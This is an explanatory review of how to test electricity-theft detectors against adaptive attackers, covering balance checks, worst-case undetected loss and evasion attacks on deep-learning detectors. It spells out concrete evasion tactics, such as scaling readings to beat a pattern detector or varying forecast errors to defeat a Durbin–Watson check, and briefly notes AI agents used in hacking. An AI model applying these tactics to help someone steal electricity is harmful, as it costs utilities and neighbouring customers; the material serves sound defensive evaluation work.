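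The B classes pass the balance check by shifting the stolen electricity onto neighbours' bills. Suppose a bakery uses 60 kWh and three homes on the same transformer use 10 kWh each. Ignoring line losses, the balance meter shows 90 kWh. If the bakery reports 40, the customers' readings add up to 70, and the utility knows that 20 kWh are missing. To hide this, the thief has to add 20 kWh to the neighbours' readings, either by altering a neighbour's meter or by drawing power from a neighbour's wiring. Badrinath Krishna and colleagues prove that any theft that passes an exact balance check must involve over-reporting at least one neighbour's consumption.

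On a flat tariff, the utility in this example bills for all 90 kWh and loses no revenue. A test that measures only lost revenue would show no harm, although three households are paying for the theft. If the bakery's readings still look typical, as in class 1B, only a victim's record looks suspicious, because it shows unusually high consumption. A detector trained to find unusually low consumption would miss the theft.

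Victims may notice their bills, however. Liu and colleagues assume that they do, and require the attack to leave every honest customer's bill unchanged. They prove that thieves on a flat tariff then gain nothing if they must also pass an exact balance check. Classes 1B and 2B on a flat tariff therefore depend on neighbours who don't notice or don't complain. In class 4B the neighbours have less reason to complain, because their bills are lower than the false price led them to expect. Badrinath Krishna and colleagues did not test that class, for lack of data. Both proofs assume an exact check, but real utilities must allow some tolerance for line losses, and a theft smaller than the tolerance can pass without involving the neighbours.

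Some classes of attack may not be worth the trouble. Among 500 customers in the Irish data, the most that anyone could gain undetected in a week by shifting reported consumption to cheaper hours was $14.30. This assumes a peak price of 21 cents, an off-peak price of 18 cents, and an attacker who could predict the week's consumption perfectly. Badrinath Krishna and colleagues doubt that anyone would use this attack alone. But the gain is proportional to the price difference, so a difference of 15 cents would raise it to about $70 a week.

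### Three attackers to test against

Knowledge is the easiest field to vary in a test while keeping the others fixed. Three levels are especially useful: a thief who ignores the detector, an outsider who builds a substitute for it, and an insider who knows everything about it. If L is the most that each can steal without an alarm, then

L(ignores it) ≤ L(substitute) ≤ L(full knowledge)

because an attacker can always disregard what they know.

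A thief who ignores the detector follows a fixed recipe, such as one of the six formulas usually used to simulate theft. Like the result of a standard accuracy test, the result of testing against this thief applies to people who carry on as before, provided the recipe resembles what they do. It also sets a minimum for the losses from a more careful thief. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to an attacker unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that gives no reason to expect success against other attackers.

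The outsider cannot reach the utility's model, so they train their own on public or old data, find false readings that pass it, and send those readings to the utility. This can work because inputs that fool one network often fool another trained for the same task. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the utility and the attacker each had 180,000 daily records from the same Irish trial, half of them altered with the same six formulas, and both trained the same three types of network. Li and colleagues call this a black-box attack, but NIST treats access to data like the utility's own as a gray-box assumption. A thief in Brazil who had Irish data and didn't know the local utility's features would probably do worse. If the attack succeeds, the test shows that an outsider with this much information can get past the detector. If it fails, a better substitute model might still succeed, so the result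 shows only the least that this type of attacker can achieve.

Li and colleagues include an insider with full knowledge to find the upper limit of what attacks can achieve. In principle, L(full knowledge) is that limit for anyone with the same access and constraints. But a test finds only the best attack the tester managed to construct, and the true worst case is usually too hard to compute. If the search is poor, the measured loss will be too low, and a less informed attacker with a better method could exceed it. A real insider may also have more access than an outsider, such as the ability to delete an alarm or change a label. That insider needs a separate description because the inequality holds only when the attackers differ in knowledge alone.

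### How strong an attacker to assume

Researchers disagree about which of these attackers deserves the most attention. Carlini and colleagues want tests to assume full knowledge, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They allow the defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out. A fresh random choice of customers to inspect would qualify, but the detector's design would not, because a utility can't quickly replace it after a leak. Experience also supports assuming full knowledge, since other researchers quickly broke most published defences for image classifiers and similar models, often because the original tests had used weak attacks.

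Apruzzese and colleagues reply that real offenders rarely need such methods. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none in which anyone had used gradients, which are calculations of how to change an input to shift a model's output. They also obtained about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's deep learning detector could not classify with confidence. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and the few they examined more closely used tricks that are decades old. They conclude that attackers take the easiest route, so a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge is still worth having.

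*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice, while others would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, adds that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice those models are parts of larger systems. A thief, for example, may have to get past a balance meter and an inspector as well as the fraud detector. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, still cites the lack of evidence that any real intruder has used a gradient-based attack.

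This evidence covers ordinary attackers well but the best ones poorly. The phishing sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed any page that evaded the detector completely. An incident database contains only what somebody noticed, and Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation with "We cannot prove it (yet)." The gap is probably wider for electricity theft, because a customer the detector never flags may never be inspected.

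*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could also search without gradients, by making random changes and keeping the best ones. This requires feedback, which a meter thief mostly lacks, but a thief could also stumble on a pattern that never leads to an inspection and tell others about it. Organised criminals already sell meter tampering in Great Britain, so the relevant skill may be the seller's rather than the average customer's.

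A utility should therefore test its detector against both a thief who ignores it, which is the better way to estimate next year's losses, and an insider, which is the better way to judge whether the utility can rely on the detector if its details leak. If losses in the two tests are close even after a thorough search for attacks, thieves have little to gain by studying the detector.

Effort is the field most likely to have changed in 2026. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with attackers using cheap models and software originally built for security testing. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary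 instructions. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that gave access to a database. But none of the weaknesses the agency saw attackers exploit were new, and *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its view that the tools provide "no new capability" beyond what typical attackers could already obtain.

Neither article mentions electricity meters or fraud detectors. The attacks they describe target systems reachable from the internet, whereas much meter tampering requires someone to be at the meter. AI agents could still help a thief by making it cheaper to break into a utility's systems, where an intruder might alter readings, or copy the detector and so gain an insider's knowledge. They could also write the code for a substitute model, which is fairly ordinary data analysis. But they would not remove a balance meter or let the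 thief learn more from inspectors' visits. For now, testers should assume that building a substitute takes little money or skill, but keep the attacker's feedback slow unless they are modelling a break-in at the utility.

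## Measuring the most an attacker can steal without an alarm

An attacker who knows a detector completely can choose readings that never set it off. Recall is then zero for every detector, so a utility can't use recall to choose between them. But detectors still differ in how much the attacker can steal. To avoid an alarm, the attacker may have to report most of their consumption with one detector but almost none with another.

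Mashima and Cárdenas (2012), in *Evaluating Electricity Theft Detectors in Smart Grid Networks*, proposed measuring the largest theft a detector would miss instead of counting how many prepared thefts it catches. This worst-case undetected loss is the most energy or money an attacker can take at a given operating point without causing an alarm. They argued that fixed examples leave out attacks that thieves have yet to invent and assume that thieves ignore the detector.

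### From false alarms to the largest loss

The calculation needs a set of m honest records x₁, …, xₘ, such as one customer's readings for one day, and a limit α on the false alarm rate. The tester begins by setting each detector's threshold so that its false alarm rate on the honest records is as close to α as possible without exceeding it:

(number of honest records that raise an alarm) / m ≤ α

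The comparison excludes any detector that can't meet the limit on false alarms. Otherwise, a detector that raises an alarm at everything would get a perfect score, because it allows no undetected theft.

The tester then plays the attacker and replaces each honest record xᵢ with a false record yᵢ, chosen to cost the utility as much as possible:

L(f) = the maximum, over all allowed y₁, …, yₘ, of the sum of C(xᵢ, yᵢ)

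Here f is the detector with its threshold fixed, and C(x, y) is the utility's loss when a customer uses x and reports y. If xᵢ raises no alarm, yᵢ must not raise one either. If the honest record xᵢ would raise an alarm, the attacker reports it unaltered, and Mashima and Cárdenas count the alarm as a false one. This last rule favours the attacker, because avoiding every alarm would mean reporting more than the true consumption on those days and stealing less overall.

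The final step is to choose the detector with the smallest L(f).

For customers on a flat tariff, the loss on one day is

C(x, y) = max(sum of true readings − sum of reported readings, 0)

The zero is there because a rational attacker stops falsifying readings when true consumption is already low. Mashima and Cárdenas assume the attacker is an insider with full knowledge and the complete history of the compromised meter.

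### A bakery that closes on Sundays

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a customer's average reading for the day falls below the lowest daily average of the past 28 days. Every day has the same number of readings, so comparing daily totals gives the same result. In this invented example, a bakery's lowest total is 24 kWh, from a Sunday two weeks ago when only the refrigerators were running.

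| Day | True use (kWh) | Most profitable report (kWh) | Hidden (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| Tuesday | 58 | 24 | 34 |
| Wednesday | 62 | 24 | 38 |
| Thursday | 61 | 24 | 37 |
| Friday | 66 | 24 | 42 |
| Saturday | 50 | 24 | 26 |
| Sunday | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Week | 379 | 166 | 213 |

On Sunday the true total is already below 24 kWh, so the baker reports it accurately and the utility gets a false alarm. On the other days the baker reports exactly 24 kWh. The detector checks only the total, so the individual readings can all be the same. Any lower total would raise an alarm, so the baker can steal at most 213 kWh that week without causing one. That is 56% of the bakery's consumption, or $42.60 at 20 cents per kWh.

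The quiet Sundays cause most of this loss because they set the limit for working days too. If the utility compared weekdays only with weekdays, and the lowest recent weekday was 54 kWh, the baker could hide just 6 kWh on Monday instead of 36. But false alarms would become more common. With one threshold for all days, only a Sunday can be the lowest day, and a new Sunday is the lowest of five about one time in five, so false alarms occur on about 2.9% of days. With separate thresholds for weekdays, Saturdays and Sundays, each new Saturday or Sunday has a one-in-five chance of raising a false alarm and each new weekday has a one-in-21 chance, so false alarms occur on about 9.1% of days. To measure how much the change reduces the loss, the utility would first have to lower the separate thresholds until false alarms were back at 2.9%.

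### When recall picks the wrong detector

The table shows an invented test of two detectors that produce the same number of false alarms. Both are tested on a 60 kWh day altered with the six usual formulas for synthetic theft. The totals detector, just described, raises an alarm if the day's total is below 24 kWh. The shape detector does not use the total. It calculates the share of the day's electricity that the bakery used in each half hour and raises an alarm if the pattern is unlike those of past days.

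| Formula | Reported (kWh) | Hidden (kWh) | Totals detector | Shape detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading halved | 30 | 30 | Misses | Misses |
| Every reading times its own random fraction | 25 | 35 | Misses | Catches |
| Zero for one stretch | 20 | 40 | Catches | Catches |
| The day's average, every time | 60 | 0 | Misses | Catches |
| The day's average times a random fraction | 27 | 33 | Misses | Catches |
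| The day backwards | 60 | 0 | Misses | Catches |

The shape detector has a recall of 83% and the totals detector a recall of 17%. The shape detector misses only the halved day, because halving every reading doesn't change the pattern. Dividing every reading by 100 doesn't change it either, so an attacker who knows this can hide more than 59 of the 60 kWh. The totals detector limits the same attacker to 36 kWh. The halved day is only one of the six cases used to calculate recall, but an attacker can use that kind of theft every day.

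The utility could also run both detectors and respond to an alarm from either. Recall would rise from the totals detector's 17% to 83%, but the worst-case loss would still be 36 kWh, because the baker could report an ordinary pattern that adds up to 24 kWh. The loss might even increase slightly, because two detectors produce more false alarms than one, and the utility would have to relax their thresholds to stay within the same limit on false alarms.

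### Five detectors on real readings

Mashima and Cárdenas tried their measure on 108 homes and businesses, using readings taken every 15 minutes over six months. They assumed nobody had tampered with the readings because the data began right after the meters were installed. For each customer, they set up a detector on 28 days of readings, tested it on the next day, then moved forward one day and repeated the process. This made 2,808 tests per detector, or 26 per customer. Whenever the real readings for the test day raised no alarm, they replaced them with the most costly false readings they could construct.

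The table gives the results at a false alarm rate of about 5%. The average customer brought in $1.256 a day, and the last column shows the loss as a share of that revenue.

| Detector | What raises an alarm | False alarm rate | Loss per customer per day | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series likelihood test | Readings too far below forecast, averaged over the day | 4.2% | $0.475 | 38% |
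| Simple average | Daily average too far below past days | 5.0% | $0.550 | 43% |
| Cumulative sum | A running total of shortfalls that grows too large | 4.9% | $0.775 | 62% |
| Weighted moving average | An average that favours recent readings and drops too low | 4.7% | $0.852 | 68% |
| Local outlier factor | A day unlike past days, with below-average consumption | 5.2% | $0.975 | 77% |

The simple average did better than three more elaborate methods, which Mashima and Cárdenas found somewhat surprising. They attribute the poor results of the cumulative sum and the weighted moving average to how quickly both methods react to a change. Honest customers also change their consumption abruptly, for example when they leave the house. To avoid constant false alarms, the thresholds had to be very lenient, and the attacker could exploit that leniency all day.

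The worst case for the simple average follows from arithmetic, as it does for the bakery. But Mashima and Cárdenas could not prove that their attack on the local outlier factor was the best possible, so the true worst-case loss for that detector may exceed 77%. A higher loss would not change the ranking, because the local outlier factor is already last.

The time-series test's first place in the ranking is less certain. The test uses an autoregressive moving average (ARMA) model to forecast each reading from earlier ones, then checks the day's average forecast error. Mashima and Cárdenas prove that this is the best test for a drop in average consumption if the model describes the customer correctly. They also call their attack on it optimal, but their proof covers only the test. A false low reading lowers later forecasts, so the timing of the under-reporting can affect how much an attacker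 steals without an alarm. If a better-timed attack could take another 5% of revenue, the time-series test would no longer beat the simple average.

The operating point is also unrealistic for most utilities. At a 5% daily false alarm rate, each honest customer would trigger an alarm about 18 times a year, and a utility with 100,000 customers would get about 5,000 false alarms a day. Mashima and Cárdenas suggest investigating mainly the large consumers, who bring in much of the revenue. A utility could instead reduce alarms by loosening the thresholds, but its losses would then be higher than those in the table.

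### A check that worked until the attack changed

The attack on the time-series test left an obvious trace. It kept the readings below the forecast by a constant amount, so the forecast errors were all nearly the same, whereas honest errors vary. Mashima and Cárdenas added a check for this using the Durbin–Watson statistic, which compares each error e with the one before it:

d = (sum of (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁)²) / (sum of eᵢ²)

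If consecutive errors are identical, the numerator is zero and so is d. If they are unrelated, d is about 2. With an alarm threshold of around 1, the check caught all the original attacks.

Mashima and Cárdenas then adjusted the attack so that consecutive errors differed while their average stayed the same. This brought d up to about 2, so the check no longer raised an alarm, and the attacker stole almost as much as before. Losses with and without the check were very similar across the range of false alarm rates they tried. If they had tested only the original attacks, they would have reported perfect detection, even though the check offered almost no protection against an attacker who adapts. They expect tests for longer-range patterns in the errors to make attacks harder, but they did not try any such tests.

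Adding the shape detector to the totals detector gave the same result. An extra check reduces the worst-case loss only if it rules out the most profitable attacks and all those nearly as profitable.

### One customer can set the maximum

Mashima and Cárdenas average the loss over customers. Badrinath Krishna and colleagues instead reported the most that any single customer could steal in a week, alongside the share of customers for whom the detector worked. Using their 500 Irish customers, they compared an older detector with a new one. The older detector checks individual readings against a forecast range, and also checks their mean and variance. The new one sorts a week's readings into ten bands by size and compares the result with the customer's history using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

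K = sum over the bands of p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is the share of this week's readings in a band, and q is the share of the customer's past readings in the same band. If the two distributions are the same, K is zero. The detector raises an alarm when K is higher than in 95% of the customer's training weeks, or 90% in a stricter version. These are the results for thieves who under-report their own consumption.

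| Detector | Share of customers for whom it worked | Most stolen by one customer in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Older detector | 10.8% | 1,541 kWh ($297) |
| New detector, 95% threshold | 72.6% | 1,541 kWh ($297) |
| New detector, 90% threshold | 83.6% | 237 kWh ($49) |

With the 95% threshold, the new detector worked for almost seven times as many customers as the older one, but the largest undetected theft stayed the same because of one customer, the eleventh-largest consumer in the data. That customer's history included a week with an unusually low average, which let a thief steal more without raising an alarm. With the stricter threshold, the detector caught this customer, and the maximum fell by 85%.

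An average over all customers would probably have shown an improvement at the 95% threshold too. The average is better for estimating a utility's total exposure, but it can hide one very profitable opportunity for theft. The maximum shows that opportunity but can depend on a single unusual history, so a utility should look at both.

The comparison also favours the new detector, because Badrinath Krishna and colleagues designed their attack to get past only the older one. They generated 50 random false weeks per customer and used the most profitable one. The 237 kWh is therefore what this attack could take, and a thief who kept the distribution of readings close to normal might take more.

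In later work, Badrinath Krishna, Gunter and Sanders (2018), in *Evaluating Detectors on Optimal Attack Vectors That Enable Electricity Theft*, estimated the economic damage from attacks that maximise fraud while evading detectors. They extended the idea to customers who sell electricity, such as households with solar panels, who can cheat by over-reporting what they generate. If a household generates 12 kWh, reports 18 kWh and receives 10 cents per kWh, it gains 60 cents that day. A detector that only watches for falling consumption would miss this fraud. To measure it, the tester only has to redefine loss and look for the highest readings that raise no alarm instead of the lowest. The researchers used consumption data from Ireland, solar generation data from the United States and Australia, and wind generation data from France. They describe their study as the first of meter fraud involving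 such small generators.

### Damage against the time between false alarms

Industrial control systems read sensors and operate equipment such as pumps and valves. An attacker who falsifies a sensor reading usually wants to move the process away from its intended state, so the loss is physical. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) adapted the measure to this setting. For each threshold, it plots the largest change an unnoticed attacker can cause per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms. A lower curve means a better detector.

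They replaced the false alarm rate because it depends on how often the detector makes a decision. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector that decides every second raises about 86 false alarms a day, while one that decides once a day raises one in almost three years. The replacement is easy to estimate:

expected time between false alarms = hours of normal operation / number of false alarms

They also rejected the usual curve of recall against false alarms because it uses the same attacks at every threshold, whereas an adaptive attacker chooses a new attack each time the threshold changes.

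Experiments by Urbina and colleagues on a room-sized water treatment plant show that a detector's early results can mislead. The plant adds acid to keep the water's pH near 7, and a pH below 5 damages its filters and pipes. In an initial trial, a detector that used a simple linear model of the process and added up deviations over time caught every attack. The researchers then designed attacks that stayed just under the threshold. Even with a more elaborate linear model, the attacker could bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes. The best nonlinear model delayed this to more than five minutes, but no model could prevent it indefinitely.

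A test in another part of the plant compared a detector that checks each water-level reading separately with one that adds up small deviations. The cumulative detector could prevent a hidden attack from causing an overflow while producing a false alarm about every 170 minutes. The other could do so only with many more false alarms. The 170-minute figure is a rough estimate because eight hours of normal operation contain only about three such alarms.

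This seems to contradict the 2012 comparison, where a cumulative sum did worse than a simple daily average. But the daily average also combines evidence over time, so it is closer to the cumulative detectors in the water plant than to a check of individual readings. A water tank's level is also far more predictable than a household's consumption. The level follows from the flow in and out, so even small deviations are suspicious, while a household's consumption can double when someone turns on an oven.

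*Detection and Forensics against Stealthy Data Falsification in Smart Metering Infrastructure* (Bhattacharjee and Das, 2018) applies the curve to electricity meters. Its detector divides the harmonic mean of a group of homes' consumption by the ordinary mean and looks for departures from the normal ratio that persist over several days. In the Texas data, an attacker who knew the detector and controlled 40% of the meters could take $0.58 an hour with 134 days between false alarms. For a group of 200 homes, this is about 17 cents per compromised meter per day.

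By comparison, the time-series test in the 2012 study allowed a loss of 47.5 cents per customer and would raise eight or nine false alarms a day in a group of 200. The two studies used different customers and different attacks, so the losses aren't directly comparable. The group detector doesn't identify the compromised meters, and Bhattacharjee and Das did not design it to catch a thief acting alone. The 134-day figure appears to come from a single false alarm in the test year, so the true interval could be very different.

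A utility can also start from the largest loss it can accept and read the corresponding number of false alarms off the curve. Cárdenas and Daescu describe doing this for a simulated chemical reactor in *Evaluating the Security of Anomaly Detection in CPS*. They found a threshold low enough that no undetected attack in the simulation could raise the pressure to the safety limit of 3,000 kPa. For the bakery, limiting the loss on a 60 kWh day to 20 kWh would require a threshold of 40 kWh. With the single threshold, every closed Sunday would then raise a false alarm, about 52 a year. The utility could decide whether the saving justifies those alarms or whether to build a detector that accounts for the Sunday closures.

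### What the measure assumes

The result depends on what the tester counts as a loss. Mashima and Cárdenas counted kilowatt-hours because all their customers paid a flat rate, and they note that other tariffs would need a different cost function. Counting kilowatt-hours would show no loss when a thief shifts reported consumption to cheaper hours. A utility that wants to protect its customers also has to include stolen electricity billed to neighbours in C. Fires and electric shocks from tampered meters are harder to include, because they depend on how the thief steals as well as how much.

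The measure is also accurate only if the tester finds the attack that steals the most without raising an alarm. For a detector that checks one total, the tester can work this out with simple arithmetic. For a deep network, the tester usually has to search for the attack and may miss it, which makes the measured loss too low. Comparing a simple detector's exact worst case with the worst case found by searching a deep network therefore tends to favour the network.

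Even an exact worst case is not a forecast of losses. The 38% in the 2012 comparison would apply if every customer were a fully informed thief with complete control of the meter. Most customers don't steal, and Mashima and Cárdenas expected detectors to do much better against ordinary attackers.

The number of thieves who adapt can also change which detector is the better choice. Return to the totals detector and the shape detector, and suppose that thieves who don't adapt use the six formulas equally often. If a caught thief gets nothing, such thieves take an average of 16.3 kWh a day past the totals detector and 5 kWh past the shape detector. Thieves who adapt take 36 and almost 60 kWh. If s is the share who adapt, the two detectors allow the same loss when

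16.3 × (1 − s) + 36 × s = 5 × (1 − s) + 60 × s

which gives s of about 0.32. The shape detector would lose the utility less money as long as fewer than about a third of thieves adapted, even though its worst case is much worse. Nobody has a good estimate of this share for a real utility, and it could grow quickly if someone published the weakness.

Bhattacharjee and Das use the cost of such an attack to judge who would attempt it. They assume that compromising a meter costs $500, a figure based on reports of a real attack, and calculate how long an undetected attacker would take to recover that money. At a threshold that gave one false alarm a year, the payback time ranged from 3.9 years with 10% of the meters compromised to 7.9 years with 50%. Few thieves would wait that long, but the payback time is proportional to the cost per meter, so at $50 the shortest would be less than five months.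 The organised sellers of meter tampering in Great Britain have a strong incentive to reduce that cost.

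## Attack tests on deep learning theft detectors and how to tell a weak test from a strong one

A deep network that reads a day of half-hourly data takes 48 numbers as input, and the set of days it accepts can be very irregular. Testers have to search that set for the days with the lowest bills they can find, so anyone using the results has to judge the search as well as the detector.

### Paying for 3 kWh out of 32

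The 2020 study by Li and colleagues appears to be the first detailed test of this kind on theft detectors. Its networks were small enough to train on a single desktop computer, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but few later studies report their results as usefully.

The data came from more than 5,000 customers in the Irish trial, and the thefts were generated with the six usual formulas. The utility's feed-forward network was 86.9% accurate, its convolutional network 93.5%, and its recurrent network 97.5%, with a false alarm rate of 2.6%. The attacker's three substitute networks had slightly different layers and were about as accurate. *SearchFromFree* (Li, Yang and Sun, 2020), an earlier conference version of the study, says the utility's and the attacker's samples had some records in common. Two random samples of 180,000 days from the 2.5 million available would overlap by about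 7%, so the shared records probably helped the attacker only a little.

Li and colleagues judged each attack by the recall it left the detector and by the average energy the false readings reported. Either number alone can mislead. A customer who hides a thousandth of a percent of their consumption will almost always pass but saves nothing, while one who reports almost zero saves nearly everything if nobody notices. The two numbers can be combined. If a flagged day brings the thief nothing, then

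average energy hidden per day = (1 − recall) × (true use − reported use)

The attack started with 1,000 days of near-zero readings, all of which the utility's networks flagged. It then adjusted the readings using gradients from either the utility's own network or a substitute. With a substitute, the attacker got past the recurrent network more than 90% of the time while reporting 2.9 kWh a day, compared with an honest average of 32.05 kWh. The feed-forward network accepted every false day at 1.4 kWh. A thief who simply scaled down the true readings had to report more than 20 kWh a day to pass more than 65% of the time.

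A thief with a 90% pass rate still risks being caught, because the network classifies each day separately. At 10% recall, the thief would trigger about three alarms in a 30-day month, while an honest customer would trigger about 0.8. A utility could use this difference by counting alarms over the month, but about 4% of honest customers would also have three or more, even if their false alarms were independent from day to day. Counting alarms also doesn't help against an attack that triggers none.

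### Why a failed attack proves little

One attack Li and colleagues tried adjusts the readings step by step and stops as soon as the network it is run against classifies them as normal. The table shows the results when the attacker ran it against the utility's own network, and when the attacker ran it against a substitute and sent the adjusted readings to the utility.

| Utility's network | Recall, full knowledge | Energy reported (kWh) | Recall, substitute | Energy reported (kWh) |
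|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0% | 0.94 | 17.4% | 1.14 |
| Convolutional | 0% | 0.23 | 100% | 0.115 |
| Recurrent | 0% | 0.02 | 100% | 0.06 |

If Li and colleagues had run only the substitute version, they could have reported that the convolutional and recurrent networks caught every attack. Other attacks in the same study, also prepared on substitutes, often evaded both networks. The recurrent network missed more than 90% of the false days in the attack described above. An attack that used a longer search evaded the convolutional network more than 70% of the time while reporting less than 4 kWh.

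The attack in the table transfers badly because it stops when its readings are barely acceptable to the substitute, and the utility's network has a slightly different threshold. As a simplified example, suppose the substitute accepts any daily total above 3.0 kWh and the utility's network accepts any above 3.2 kWh. An attack that stops at 3.01 kWh always fails against the utility's network. A thief who reports 3.5 kWh passes both and pays for only about half a kilowatt-hour more.

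An attack can fail because the detector would flag every low reading, or because the search didn't find the low readings that would pass. The attack on the recurrent network failed for the second reason, since the full-knowledge column shows that some days totaling 0.02 kWh did pass. Most published tests don't include the stronger full-knowledge attack, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

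Full knowledge doesn't guarantee a strong attack either. An attack that made a single adjustment to the readings got past the convolutional network at most about 44% of the time, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network. With the same knowledge, the step-by-step attack in the table got past it every time.

### Defences tested with attacks meant for something else

Li and colleagues also tried a defence, distillation, in which the utility trains one network as usual, then trains a second of the same design on the first one's probabilities, such as "93% likely to be theft", instead of the plain labels. This tends to make the second network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Against a single-adjustment attack prepared on a substitute, distillation cut the best pass rate on the recurrent network from 94% to 72%. The energy reported rose from 3.6 to 4.6 kWh, and the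 average energy hidden fell from about 27 to 20 kWh a day. With the longer search, the attacker still passed about 70% of the time while reporting less than 4 kWh.

The other two networks seemed to gain more, with pass rates of 0% and 9% in one of the tests. But the distilled feed-forward network also raised more false alarms, 16.3% compared with 10.0%, so part of its improvement may come from flagging more often overall. Li and colleagues discuss only attacks prepared on substitutes and don't mention redesigning any for the distilled networks. An attacker who expected distillation could distil the substitute too, and an insider could attack the distilled network directly. The study therefore shows that distillation hinders an attacker who doesn't know about it, but doesn't show how much it would hinder one who expects it or has inside access.

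Takiddin, Ismail and Serpedin report a more optimistic result in *Robust Detection of Electricity Theft Against Evasion Attacks in Smart Grids*, but it raises a similar question. They tested four existing types of detector on Irish data, then proposed an ensemble that passes the readings through an autoencoder, recurrent layers and a feed-forward layer in turn. They mixed evasive cases into the ordinary test set so that they made up 5%, 10% or 15% of it. The table gives the results for their strongest attack at 15%.

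| Detector | Recall before | Recall after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (not a deep network) | 89.2% | 66.7% | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Feed-forward | 90.8% | 70.4% | 9.3% | 29.7% |
| Recurrent | 91.5% | 71.6% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Autoencoder with attention | 94.1% | 76.7% | 5.2% | 23.2% |
| Proposed ensemble | 95.7% | 90.1% | 2.3% | 7.9% |

The existing detectors lost around 20 percentage points of recall, while the ensemble lost 5.6. The ensemble lost one to three points when a smaller share of cases was evasive. But Takiddin and colleagues write that they tested the ensemble on the same datasets as the other detectors, and they don't mention recomputing the attack against it. If they reused readings designed to fool other models, the 90.1% measures how poorly those readings transfer to the ensemble. The early-stopping attack would have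 given two of Li and colleagues' networks an even better score.

The figures are also hard to reconcile with the description of the test. Altering thieves' readings can't change how a fixed detector classifies honest customers, yet the false alarm rates at least tripled. For the support vector machine's recall to fall from 89.2% to 66.7%, at least a quarter of the thefts would have to be evasive cases, even if it missed every one. For its false alarm rate to rise to 32.9%, at least a quarter of the honest cases would have to be altered as well. Because the test set was balanced between honest and theft cases, either change alone could fit within 15% of it, but the two together would take up about a quarter. The detectors or their thresholds may have changed between runs, or the percentages may mean something else. Either way, the comparison is weak evidence that the ensemble is robust.

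Later studies offer stronger evidence of better attacks than of better defences. *XAI-Based Accurate Anomaly Detector That Is Robust Against Black-Box Evasion Attacks* (2024) mentions an attack by Badr and colleagues that succeeded 97% of the time against a detector serving all kinds of customers. The paper's own undefended detector, an autoencoder combined with another anomaly detector, fell from 97.5% recall to 46.7% under an attack prepared on a substitute model. The false alarm rate stayed the same, as expected when only thieves change their readings.

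The defence in that paper groups similar customers together and trains a detector for each group on explanations instead of readings. An explanation here is a set of numbers estimating how much each reading contributed to a model's output. Recall stayed above 92% in every group, against five kinds of attack. But the simulated attacker didn't know that the defence used explanations, and the researchers left a full-knowledge test to future work. That test is important because a thief who knew about the defence would look for readings whose explanations also seem ordinary. The paper cites an attack on skin cancer classifiers that let the attacker choose both the diagnosis and its explanation.

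Alkuwari, Albaseer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ConvLSTM Model With Deep Reinforcement Learning for Stealth Attack Detection*, trained an AI agent by trial and error to report as little consumption as possible without triggering an alarm. Conventional detectors were only 17% accurate against it. The researchers then used adversarial training, in which a detector is trained on examples the agent has produced, and the new detector caught 95.12% of the attack examples. This result shows that a network can learn to recognise the output of an attack it was trained on, but not whether theft became harder. Testing that would require retraining the agent against the new detector. In tests by Zhang on six theft detectors, adversarial training recovered only about 16% against a newer attack and distillation about 10%, much less than either did against older attacks.

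Other detectors have also failed under attack. *Adversarial measurements for convolutional neural network-based energy theft detection model* (Nirmal, Patil and Shinde, 2025) presents an attack designed for a convolutional network combined with AdaBoost, a method that pools many simple classifiers, and describes most theft detection models as vulnerable to evasion. As of late 2026, there is good evidence that undefended deep networks fail against attacks designed for them. The high scores for defences come from tests using attacks that were not clearly designed for the defence.

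Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* that many defences for machine learning across the power system mainly protect against attack patterns already seen. They favour defences that keep changing, such as a pool of different detectors that vote, because readings designed to fool one model often fail to fool another. This is reasonable, but Li and colleagues' results show that whether such readings also fool other models depends on the attack. A test of such a pool should therefore include a search for readings that fool most of its detectors at once.

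At USENIX Security 2026, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, reported the same lesson for defences of language models.

### Signs of a weak search

Readers can often spot a weak attack search by comparing results within the same study. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists several warning signs from image recognition, and most of them also apply to theft detection if the tester measures an attack's success by the amount of energy stolen.

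An attacker with full knowledge of the detector should do at least as well as one with only a substitute model. But on Li and colleagues' convolutional network, the single-adjustment attack with full knowledge passed at most 44% of the time, while the longer search on a substitute passed more than 70%, so the 44% figure was well below the worst case. A tester can avoid this error by trying every attack on every case and keeping the most damaging result. *Robust Data-Driven Detection of Electricity Theft Adversarial Evasion Attacks in Smart Grids* (Takiddin, Ismail and Serpedin), the 2023 follow-up to the ensemble study, gives results in the expected order. According to the summary in *XAI-Based Accurate Anomaly Detector That Is Robust Against Black-Box Evasion Attacks*, the detectors lost up to 22.2% against a black-box attacker, 26.9% against a gray-box one and 35.8% against a white-box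 one.

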